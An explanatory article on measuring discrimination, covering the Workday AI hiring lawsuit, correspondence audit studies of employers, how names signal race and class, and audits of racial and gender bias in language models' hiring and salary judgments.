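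A consistent choice is not necessarily biased, either. One contestant asked a chatbot whether to hire a data-science student or a language model for a data analysis job, and considered its preference for the language model biased. Contestants were also competing for prizes of up to $1,000 and looking for the worst output they could get, so the 80% doesn't measure how often ordinary requests produce bias.

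The contest was more informative about the kinds of bias that exist, including one that an audit varying only names would have missed. According to Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, the winning entry revealed a preference for conventional good looks. Models judged a person with clear skin more trustworthy than one with acne, and a person with high cheekbones more employable than one with low ones.

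### One applicant's rejections

Hiring complaints are harder to interpret, because rejected applicants rarely have anyone else's result to compare with their own, even a spouse's. The best-known case is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

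A hundred straight rejections can happen by chance to an applicant whose odds are well below average. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had an independent 7.6% chance, an applicant would have only about a 0.04% chance of 100 straight rejections. But applicants' chances vary widely, and someone with a 1% chance each time would get no offers in 100 applications about 37% of the time.

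The rejections suggest that Mobley's chances were low, but they don't show why, because his race, age, disability and work history stayed the same across the applications. The speed of some replies suggests that no person read those applications carefully, but an automatic check for a required license could also reject somebody within hours.

Derek Mobley does not have to prove his case against Workday from his own record alone. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective action on age discrimination. She reasoned that statistical evidence could establish the overall effect of a common screening policy even if the effect varied between employers, as Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports.

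On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, including those of applicants from outside the state. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story published by Claims Journal, reports that she let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through signs such as employment gaps, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

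The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify nationwide classes. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that, for the great majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

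Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a rejection as a sign that the AI was responsible, but it is poor evidence that the features are harmless. People who join such a case have mostly had bad results everywhere, so their outcomes would look alike with or without a biased tool. A useful comparison would also include applicants who got interviews.

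### Why the number of complaints does not give a rate

People share striking cases and ignore unremarkable ones, which can make a system look biased even when it treats two groups equally. Suppose 100,000 couples apply for a credit card, and the lender gives the husband a much higher limit in 5,000 couples and the wife a much higher limit in another 5,000. If 1 in 50 couples complains when the husband gets more, but only 1 in 1,000 when the wife does, the public will see 100 complaints about women's low limits and 5 about men's.

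The number of complaints depends on how many people used the system, how often it produced the result they complain about and how likely the people affected were to report it. Outsiders seldom know any of these. Even 15,000 people in a lawsuit could indicate a serious problem or be a tiny share of applicants, because Workday's customers receive hundreds of millions of applications a year.

The publicity a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is true. Shen and colleagues contrast two disputes over online ratings. Small businesses accused Yelp of hiding their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They discussed their suspicions on Yelp's forum, and many lawsuits and much publicity followed, but nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who chose the lowest mark in every category found that the site still gave the hotel 2.5 out of 10. This distortion was real, but guests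 could not talk to one another on the site, and few people heard about it.

Expectations also affect which cases people think are worth investigating. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play characters from different groups and make everyday decisions. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which the groups had behaved differently, and asked which case needed review more urgently. The stakes influenced people more than the size of the difference did, and some accepted differences that matched their stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic.

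Selective reporting can hide discrimination as well as exaggerate it. Most of the people who complained to New York's regulator about the Apple Card had good access to credit elsewhere and were surprised by a refusal or low limit. Applicants used to refusals had less reason to be surprised and may never have complained. Applicants are even less likely to report a small penalty on their rating, because they cannot see it.

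## How matched applications detect discrimination

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. British researchers were using the method by 1970. The best-known American example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), which tested employers in Boston and Chicago.

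### The steps of a correspondence study

1. Choose the vacancies. Bertrand and Mullainathan took job ads from the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* in 2001 and 2002, for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service work. They left out ads that asked people to call or appear in person.
2. Build the applications. They started from résumés that real job seekers had posted online and removed the names and contact details. They then used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and the reverse, replacing schools and past employers with local ones. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality, and added extras such as computer skills or volunteer work to the better ones.
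3. Assign the signal at random. Most ads received four résumés, two of each quality. A random draw gave one of each quality a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White one, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.
4. Submit the applications. The researchers faxed most of them, and varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters so that the four would not look alike.
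5. Record the responses. Each application carried the number of a voice mailbox, and some had an email address. An invitation to interview counted as a callback.
6. Compare the share of callbacks under White names with the share under Black names.

The résumés sent to each employer had different contents to avoid suspicion, so they were not strictly matched pairs, and any one of them might have been better than the others. But the researchers assigned the names at random, so over thousands of applications the two sets of names ended up on equally good résumés. Applicants with White names had an average of 7.86 years of experience, compared with 7.83 for those with Black names, and 72% of each group had a college degree.

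Assigning names to applications at random lets researchers draw a causal conclusion. In ordinary employment data, a White and a Black worker who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer, who has seen their full applications and met them. A gap in their outcomes could therefore come from anything the researcher did not see. In the experiment, the name is unrelated to the rest of the application except by chance, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the name.

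Earlier American researchers had sent pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for jobs in person. They matched the two on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days to interview in the same way. Bertrand and Mullainathan list three weaknesses of this design. First, matched testers still differ in many ways that an employer might notice. Second, the testers know the purpose of the study, and may behave differently in the interview if they expect unfair treatment. In one study, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. Third, the high cost limits researchers to a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can determine the result.

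Written applications avoid these problems. Researchers can send the same résumé under a White name to one employer and a Black name to another, without the variation in behavior that testers can introduce. Résumés also cost little to send. However, the experiment stops at the invitation to interview, whereas the testers could go on to receive a job offer.

### Boston and Chicago

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 ads. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. White names therefore got 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so a White name helped roughly as much as eight more years of experience.

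The relative gap was almost the same in both cities. Employers who called themselves equal opportunity employers in their ads did not treat applications with Black names any better than other employers did, and neither did federal contractors.

A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Chance could easily explain the increase for Black names.

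The results look less clear when sorted by ad.

| Response to the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| No callbacks | 83.4% |
| Equal numbers of White and Black names called back | 4.8% |
| More White names called back | 8.4% |
| More Black names called back | 3.5% |

Most employers called nobody, so their responses don't show how they would have treated the two groups. Among those who called more applicants from one group, over a quarter called more applicants with Black names. Some of these employers may have preferred Black applicants, but some probably preferred the résumés that happened to carry Black names. Some employers who called more applicants with White names must also have been responding to the résumés rather than the names, so an uneven response to four résumés does not show that a particular employer discriminated.

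### 108 large employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied to each company many times so they could study individual companies as well as the whole market. They chose 108 large firms, nearly all from the Fortune 500 or owned by companies on that list, and sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different US county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with a Black name and a White name in each pair and a day or two between pairs. In total, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

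Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. These are almost exactly the rates in the earlier example of a recruiter with 200 applicants, who had very little chance of noticing the difference. Kline and colleagues had about 42,000 applications per group, and their standard error was only 0.17 points. They sent both kinds of names to the same jobs, so differences between jobs largely canceled out. Otherwise, the standard error would have been about 0.3 points.

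The correct overall figure for this gap is 2.1 points, but some later papers give it as 1.6. Gao and colleagues, for instance, describe 1.6 as the gap "after conditioning on employer-by-occupation fixed effects", meaning that it compares applications for the same kind of work at the same employer. The main text of the original article reports no such average. Its closest analysis, which allows for differences between firms and between job titles, gives 1.96 points. The article uses 1.6 for other quantities, including an estimate of how much the gap varies between firms and the gap for a baseline group of men under 40 whose résumés list no associate degree, clubs or pronouns. The choice of figure matters when researchers use human employers as a benchmark for language models, because a model with a 2.1-point gap would match employers if the benchmark were 2.1 but look worse than them if it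 were 1.6.

Percentages can also make studies look more different than they are. The 2.1-point gap at the large firms is 9% of the contact rate for Black names, compared with 50% in Boston and Chicago. The large firms contacted applicants much more often, so a similar gap in points is a smaller percentage. Kline and colleagues cite two other American experiments with gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, equal to 23% and 17% of the callback rates for Black names.

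The gap differs greatly between firms. Some of the measured variation is chance, since each firm received at most about a thousand applications. Kline and colleagues removed the chance variation by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured gaps. The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. They estimate that the 20% of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the 20% with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. The estimated gap averaged 4.0 points among eight car dealers and auto-service companies, but 1.0 point among five banks and credit firms.

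The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points. Clothing stores favored women by about 6 points on average, while two wholesalers of durable goods favored men by about 3. These differences don't show up in the overall average.

Race gaps were smaller at companies that contacted applicants from only a few phone numbers, a sign of centralized hiring. Kline and colleagues suspect that formal procedures leave less room for individual bias, though other differences between the companies could also explain the pattern.

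They also checked whether the hiring software mattered, since 83 of the firms took applications through an outside platform. They concluded that the platforms explained 0.1% of the variation between firms. That figure seems to contain a misplaced decimal point. The article gives standard deviations of about 0.6 points between platforms and 1.85 points between firms, which would make the platforms' share (0.6 / 1.85)², or about 10%. Even at 10%, most of the variation did not come from the platforms.

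### What the responses reveal about one employer

Suppose an employer receives two applications with White names and two with Black names for a job, and calls back only the two with White names. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, developed a way to estimate the probability that the employer is discriminating in filling that job. They count it as discrimination if an applicant's chance of a callback depends on race, even if none of the fictitious applicants lost a callback because of it.

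Four responses are too few to judge a job on their own, so the method combines them with evidence about employers in general from thousands of other responses. This requires an estimate of how much callback rates vary across jobs, which researchers can get by sending each job more than one application of each kind. Suppose employers call back 10% of White applicants overall. If every job has the same 10% rate, two White applicants to the same job will both get a callback at 1% of jobs. If half the jobs have a 20% rate and the other half never call anyone back, both will get a callback at 2% of jobs. The average is 10% either way, but the number of double callbacks shows how much the jobs differ. Similarly, comparing callbacks to White and Black applicants at the same job shows how much the racial gap varies.

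Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, an earlier version of the article, work through the example of the two White callbacks with the data from Boston and Chicago. If race makes no difference at a job that calls back two of the four applicants, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely, so the chance that both are White is 1 in 6. The researchers estimate that at most 56% of the jobs with two callbacks do not discriminate. Among all jobs with two callbacks, 34% called only the White applicants. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a job with this pattern does not discriminate is at most

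(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

or 27%, which leaves at least a 73% probability that it does. The answer is a limit because four applications per job cannot pin down exactly how many jobs discriminate.

The method assumes that an employer judges each application for a job independently, by the same standard. An employer who calls the first suitable applicant and ignores the rest would violate this assumption. Kline and Walters tested the assumption and found it fitted the data reasonably well.

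The probability also depends on the statistical model. For a later experiment with recent college graduates, the same kind of calculation implied that employers discriminated in at least 85% of the jobs for which they called back two White applicants and no Black ones. A more detailed model of that experiment put the probability at 62%, rising to 80% if the White applicants had the weaker résumés. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and a regulator should be wary of treating any one of them as the probability that a particular employer broke the law.

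A regulator who investigates employers on this evidence has to balance missed cases against false accusations. Under the detailed model, about 17% of jobs discriminate. Kline and Walters calculate that an experiment with ten applications per job could correctly identify 7% of the jobs that discriminate while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would identify about 120 of the 1,700 that discriminate and falsely accuse fewer than 17 of the other 8,300.

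| | Jobs that discriminate | Jobs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 |
| Accused | about 120 | fewer than 17 |
| Not accused | about 1,580 | more than 8,280 |

Most accusations would be correct, but the regulator would miss more than 90% of the jobs where employers discriminate. A better choice of résumés could raise the share identified to about 10%. If the regulator instead accused the employer whenever a job's result was significant at the 1% level, it would make more accusations, but most would be wrong. It could make false accusations over up to 83 of the 8,300 jobs where employers do not discriminate, and with so few applications per job, it would detect few of the jobs where they do.

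Kline and colleagues had far more applications to work with at the level of a whole company. For each firm, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the firm treated both groups alike. It was below 0.05 at 31 of the 108 firms, compared with about five expected by chance alone. They used the high p-values to estimate how many of the low ones were false alarms. Firms that treat both groups alike produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of high values limits how many such firms there can be. They estimated this limit at 39%, or about 42 firms.

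They could then extend the list of suspected firms until the expected share of false alarms reached 5%. The list ended at the firm with the 23rd-lowest p-value, 0.0257. Among 42 firms without a gap, about 42 × 0.0257 ≈ 1.1 would have a p-value that low by chance, so about one of the 23 listed firms probably has no gap. But if at most 42 firms have no gap, at least 66 have one, and the list misses about 44 of them.

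The list also depends on looking only for discrimination against Black names. When the researchers allowed for firms that favored either group, only eight qualified for it. They had some reason to look in one direction, because they found no evidence that any firm favored Black names.

The firms' measured gaps also need correction, because the largest ones are probably large partly by chance. Kline and colleagues adjusted each gap toward the typical gap across all the firms, and adjusted the less precise measurements more. One restaurant company's gap shrank from 5.6 points to 3.4.

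A lawsuit requires more than a high probability of discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that the law has to identify a specific decision that discrimination affected, so that there is someone to sue. Kline and colleagues think it is unclear whether a correspondence study could win a case on its own, but they expect it could help a regulator decide whom to investigate.

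### When unseen qualities vary more in one group

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that a gap can appear even when two groups have the same average ability and equally good résumés, because one group's unseen qualities may vary more than the other's.

Suppose an employer wants workers who score at least 70 points. Each worker's score is the points for what the résumé shows, plus or minus points for qualities it doesn't show. The points for unseen qualities follow a bell curve that averages zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. Assume each group's callback rate equals its applicants' chance of scoring at least 70.

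| Résumé | Penalty against group B | Group A called back | Group B called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | None | 16% | 31% |
| 80 points | None | 84% | 69% |
| 60 points | 10 points | 16% | 16% |
| 80 points | 10 points | 84% | 50% |

An applicant with a weak résumé reaches the bar only with unusually good unseen qualities, which are more common in group B because it varies more. An applicant with a strong résumé fails only if the unseen qualities are unusually bad, which is also more common in group B. A researcher who sends only weak résumés will therefore find a preference for group B, and one who sends only strong résumés will find a preference for group A, though the employer holds both groups to the same bar. The reverse problem appears in the third row, where the employer takes 10 points off everyone in group B but the callback rates are equal. Decker makes the general point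 in *What Can We Know About Discrimination in America?* that the size of the gap, and whether there is one at all, depends on how the résumé compares with the hiring threshold.

An employer who sees only a written application cannot observe these qualities either, but may believe that they vary more in one group and so give the same résumé different odds depending on the applicant's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* notes that it is generally unlawful even if profitable. The finding that a name changed an employer's response therefore stands despite the objection, but the size of the gap may be a poor measure of how heavily an employer penalizes a group, and equal callback rates for one standard of résumé do not guarantee equal treatment for another.

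Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argued that such experiments provided little evidence of discrimination in the labor market, partly because they measure the average firm. If workers can avoid hostile employers, their prospects depend on how they are treated at the firms where they look for work. Kline and colleagues question whether workers know which firms to avoid. They suspect that the names of their 23 firms would surprise the public and even the companies themselves.

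*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) shows how to correct for unequal variation if the study includes résumés of different quality. The last two rows of the table illustrate the idea. Improving the résumé by 20 points moves group A from 16% to 84%, or from one standard deviation below the bar to one above it, so a standard deviation in group A is 10 points. The same improvement moves group B from 16% to 50%, or from one standard deviation below the bar to the bar itself, so a standard deviation in group B is 20 points. With the weaker résumé, group A is therefore 10 points below the bar and group B is 20 points below it. The difference is the hidden 10-point penalty.

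The correction works only if employers value the improvement equally in both groups. In Boston and Chicago, a better résumé helped applicants with Black names less. Employers may have been more uncertain about those applicants, or they may have given them less credit for the same achievements. Callback rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. Many correspondence studies cannot attempt the correction because their résumés are all of the same quality.

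### What the method covers

A correspondence study measures the first response to an application, not who gets the job or what it pays. An employer who invites both groups to interview at the same rate may still discriminate after the interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan expected fewer interviews to mean fewer job offers, but could not measure how many fewer.

The results also apply only to the kinds of jobs the researchers could reach. Bertrand and Mullainathan studied four types of work advertised in newspapers. Kline and colleagues studied entry-level jobs at very large companies whose websites their software could handle. Large employers may discriminate less than small ones, as a Canadian experiment found. This could partly explain why Kline and colleagues found a relative gap of 9%, well below the 36% reported in a review of recent American studies. Neither experiment covers jobs that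 people find through friends and relatives.

The callback gap is an average over many jobs, and individual jobs can differ greatly. Kline and colleagues calculate that employers discriminated against Black names for at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment, and for at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 firms on their list. The true shares could be much higher. If employers discriminated for only 7% of jobs, an average gap of about 2 percentage points would mean a gap of nearly 30 points at those jobs and none at the others.

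Finally, the applications signal race only through a name. Some employers may not notice the name or associate it with a race, and the results may not apply to the many Black applicants whose names do not suggest their race.

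## What a name tells the reader of an application

A name meant to signal race or gender may fail to do so, and it may also suggest the applicant's schooling, income, age or nationality. The choice of names therefore affects the size of a measured gap and how it can be interpreted.

### How researchers choose names

Researchers often start with birth records, which show how often parents in each group choose a name. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used records of more than 16 million births in California between 1961 and 2000. They gave each name an index from 0 to 100:

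100 × (share of Black children with the name) / (share of Black children with the name + share of White children with the name)

A name scores 100 if only Black children have it and 50 if it is equally common in both groups. DeShawn scores close to 100, since 403 of the 405 children with that name were Black. Molly scores close to zero, since only 6 of 2,328 Mollys were Black.

The index compares rates within each group, not numbers of people. Suppose 4 in 1,000 Black children and 1 in 1,000 White children have a certain name. The name scores 80, but if there are four times as many White children as Black children, half of the children with the name are White.

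*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) uses data on New York births from 1994 to 2012. About 80% of the children named Jamal had Black mothers, but only 56% of those named Keisha did. Only 18.9% of Black children had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did, so audits that rely on such names leave out most Black applicants.

A surname can strengthen the signal that an applicant is Black, but few surnames are suitable. In the 2000 census, 90% of people with the surname Washington were Black, as were 75% of those with the surname Jefferson. Only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames belonged mostly to Black people.

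Birth records show who has a name but not how readers perceive it, so Gaddis asked 7,881 American online workers which race they associated with a set of names. They identified the Black first names as Black 75% of the time when no surname was given, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one. Recognition varied even more between first names. With a Black surname, more than 95% of raters recognized DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% recognized Bria, Sade and Jasmine as Black.

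Discrimination looks smaller than it is when some employers don't recognize the race a name is meant to signal. Suppose employers who read a name as Black are 4 percentage points less likely to call the applicant back, while employers who miss the signal treat everyone alike. The measured gap will be about 3.7 points if 92% of employers recognize the names, but 2.4 points if 60% do, even though the employers are just as prejudiced. Gaddis found 89 correspondence studies that signaled race through names, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived those names.

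Researchers can now choose from names that others have tested. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) contains ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested 600 full names. Their 4,026 respondents gave 44,170 evaluations, each covering the person's likely race, income, education and citizenship.

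Researchers asked the people who gave these ratings to think about what a name suggests. A recruiter reading 200 applications may pay less attention to what each name suggests.

### What else a name suggests

Two names can be equally associated with being Black but suggest different social classes. In the New York records, about 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But 57% of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 13% of those who chose DaQuan.

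Using names like Jabari doesn't avoid the problem, because people are less likely to recognize them as Black. Raters recognized 92% of the Black names given by the least educated mothers, but only 60% of those given by the most educated. The names that signal race most clearly therefore also tend to suggest a poorer background. If employers respond worse to DaQuan than to Jabari, they may dislike the suggestion of poverty, or they may be more likely to notice that DaQuan is Black.

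Readers infer social class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents for *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. On average, respondents thought that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and they rated people with Hispanic names lower still on both.

In the fifth survey, the researchers told respondents a named person's education, as a résumé would. The person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public university or a degree from a private Ivy League school. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with White names and the same education. The difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates, but it did not disappear.

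Names also suggest nationality and age. Respondents in the 2023 surveys thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. An English first name made someone with an Asian surname seem more likely to be a citizen. The sociologist Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as White than as Black. Birth records poorly predicted the ages people imagined. An old-fashioned name on a recent graduate's résumé may therefore look odd to an employer for reasons unrelated to race.

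Some of what readers infer from a name may be accurate. Fryer and Levitt compared Black women of the same age and education who lived in the same zip code. Those with names that no White person had were about 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother than those with names equally common among Black and White people. An employer who used names to guess applicants' backgrounds would be practicing statistical discrimination, which is generally unlawful.

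They also found little evidence that a distinctively Black name harms a person's life. Among Black women with similar backgrounds at birth, those with such names later had about as much education and were about as likely to have private health insurance as the others. This is compatible with the lower callback rates in audits, because employers see an applicant's race at the interview whatever the name, and many people find jobs without sending a résumé to a stranger. The comparison also included only Black women, so it doesn't show how employers treat Black applicants relative to White ones.

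It is less clear how much the other associations affect decisions. Two studies of emails to American politicians reached different conclusions, and neither measured how employers behave. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, found that state legislators' reply rates were related to the low social status that a name suggested, even among names of the same race. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, found no evidence that legislators responded to anything but race. Butler and Homola used public records to measure what each name could signal, whereas Landgrave and Weller surveyed people's perceptions. Records may miss what readers believe, as Johfre found with age, but Landgrave and Weller's survey covered only 12 names.

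### How the choice of names can change the result

Gaddis compares three experiments, one of them his own, on how employers treat graduates of for-profit colleges. The researchers worked in many of the same cities at around the same time, but their findings on racial discrimination differed. The team that found no discrimination had given its Black applicants ordinary or typically White first names and Black surnames. In Gaddis's survey, people read 68% of such combinations as White, so many employers in that experiment may not have realized that an applicant was meant to be Black. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

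Using very few names creates another problem, because employers may like or dislike a particular name for reasons unrelated to race. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, a hiring experiment carried out around the protests against police violence, used twelve full names chosen with the help of Gaddis's work and paired each with one previous career. The Black former police officer was Jabari Washington, and his White counterpart was Ethan Becker. A difference in how employers treated the two could come from race or from how employers feel about the names Jabari and Ethan.

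Sending more résumés under the same names doesn't solve this. Suppose callback rates for names within each group have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one name per group, the measured gap will typically miss the true gap between the groups by

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

even if the researchers send a million applications. With 50 names per group, the error falls to 2.8 / √50, or about 0.4 points. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names per group for this reason. In the same example, two names would reduce the error only to 2 points.

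### Whether an experiment can change race

Scholars disagree about whether a name experiment can measure the effect of race. One long-standing objection is that a cause must be something that could be changed, and no experimenter can change an applicant's race.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that an experimenter can change the race that a decision-maker perceives. They treat the moment of first perception as the start of the experiment, so the experimenter can hold constant anything settled before then, such as the applicant's degree.

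This also helps clarify the problem of class. If an employer decides an applicant is Black and therefore assumes she is poor, the assumption is part of the effect of perceived race, and removing it would understate the discrimination. If the name suggests poverty but not race, as an unusual White name might, the assumption is a separate influence and the researcher should remove it. Crabtree and colleagues describe the same choice in their 2022 article. Researchers studying how employers treat Black applicants in practice may want names that carry the usual assumptions about class, while those trying to isolate race need Black and White names that suggest the same class.

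Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, argue that race is a combination of elements, such as skin color, dialect, neighborhood and class. Researchers can't change the whole combination, but they can show people a racial cue and observe the response, or study one element within a single group. Comparing DaQuan with Jabari takes the second approach, but readers recognize one name more often than the other, which complicates the comparison.

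In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea that race can be separated from everything else in this way. She argues that race is a social category that affects what other facts about a person mean, so two candidates whose applications differ only by race are not equivalent. For example, an employer may see a degree from a historically Black college as an ordinary choice on a résumé under the name Jamal Washington, but may wonder why Jake Becker went there.

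The three positions support different conclusions about the callback gap in Boston and Chicago. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, researchers can claim that perceiving an applicant as Black reduced callbacks, provided the names affected employers only through that perception. Under Sen and Wasow's, they can claim that exposure to these racial cues reduced callbacks, but they would need further experiments to learn which element mattered. For Kohler-Hausmann, the gap can be evidence of discrimination only together with an account of what race means in that society and what fair treatment requires, an account that random assignment cannot supply.

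The narrower finding that changing the name changed the response holds on all three views. US courts also ask whether changing one thing would have changed the outcome, the kind of comparison Kohler-Hausmann criticizes.

### Rare names and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A familiar name such as Emily may be a single token, while an unusual name may take several. The familiar name will also have appeared far more often in the model's training text.

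Both differences overlap with race. In Fryer and Levitt's records, nearly 30% of Black girls had a name given to no other child born in California that year, compared with about 5% of White children. The median Black child shared a name with 23 others, and the median White child with 351. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) found that the number of tokens in a name and the demographic group associated with it both affected how models answered questions about everyday social situations.

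An auditor can separate the effect of a name's rarity from the effect of the race it suggests by adding rare White names and common Black names to the test. If a model marks down rare names regardless of race, it may not be reacting to race. Black applicants would still be marked down more often, because a larger share of them have rare names. That would resemble disparate impact more than disparate treatment, and the remedy would be different.

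### Dialect, conversation and direct statements

A name is also only one way to tell a model which group a person belongs to. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four ways: a name, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with someone from the group, and a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans. They sent 14.8 million requests to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The requests asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer was breaking the law, and race and gender should not have affected the answers.

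The choice of cue often changed the apparent direction of bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that the researchers examined, the model favored Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, by more than chance would explain. About a third of the time, an auditor who used a single cue for race would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported.

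Three lists of names changed the answers in almost identical ways, with correlations of about 0.99. The correlation was just as high between Black and White names, so most of the change probably came from adding any name at all. The agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence that they signal race equally well.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of the explicit statements but for only 9% to 36% of the Black names, depending on the list. It may have avoided guessing, so the lower figures don't show that it failed to associate the names with race. In most of the nine combinations, though, the race a model inferred predicted its answers better than the race the researchers intended to signal.

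Dialect could affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer the user's race. The small model OLMo2-7B never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model. The translation also changed the request's reading level, and reading level was related to the answers in all nine combinations. Some of the apparent response to race may therefore be a response to simpler sentences.

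### Twelve versions of 2,484 résumés

Real résumés often contain several of these signals together. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, using 2,484 anonymized résumés from a public collection. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for a woman and one for a man in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. They kept work history, education and skills the same across versions.

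Four things changed:

- the name, with a title such as Mr. or Mrs.
- the pronouns after the name
- a line about affiliations and, for some groups, a language
- gendered descriptions, such as "understanding" and "people manager" for women or "technical" and "technical lead" for men

Each group had between 670 and 1,452 different full names, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés, so a few unusual names could not determine the result.

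The researchers gave every version to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. They told each model to act as an ordinary recruiter without bias training in one condition and as a senior HR expert with fairness training in the other. In each role, the model estimated a salary, suggested ten job titles and wrote a short recommendation.

When the instructions were to consider the whole profile, the male version received a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations. The difference ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It appeared for all six racial and ethnic groups, but the six results are not independent because the same gendered descriptions were used for every group.

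Asking the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. Across five models and three instructions, the gap was significantly smaller for the senior expert than for the other role in seven of 15 comparisons and larger in two. When told to base the salary on the name alone, the models produced a larger gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. They still received the full résumé, and the instruction itself may have encouraged them to rely on the name.

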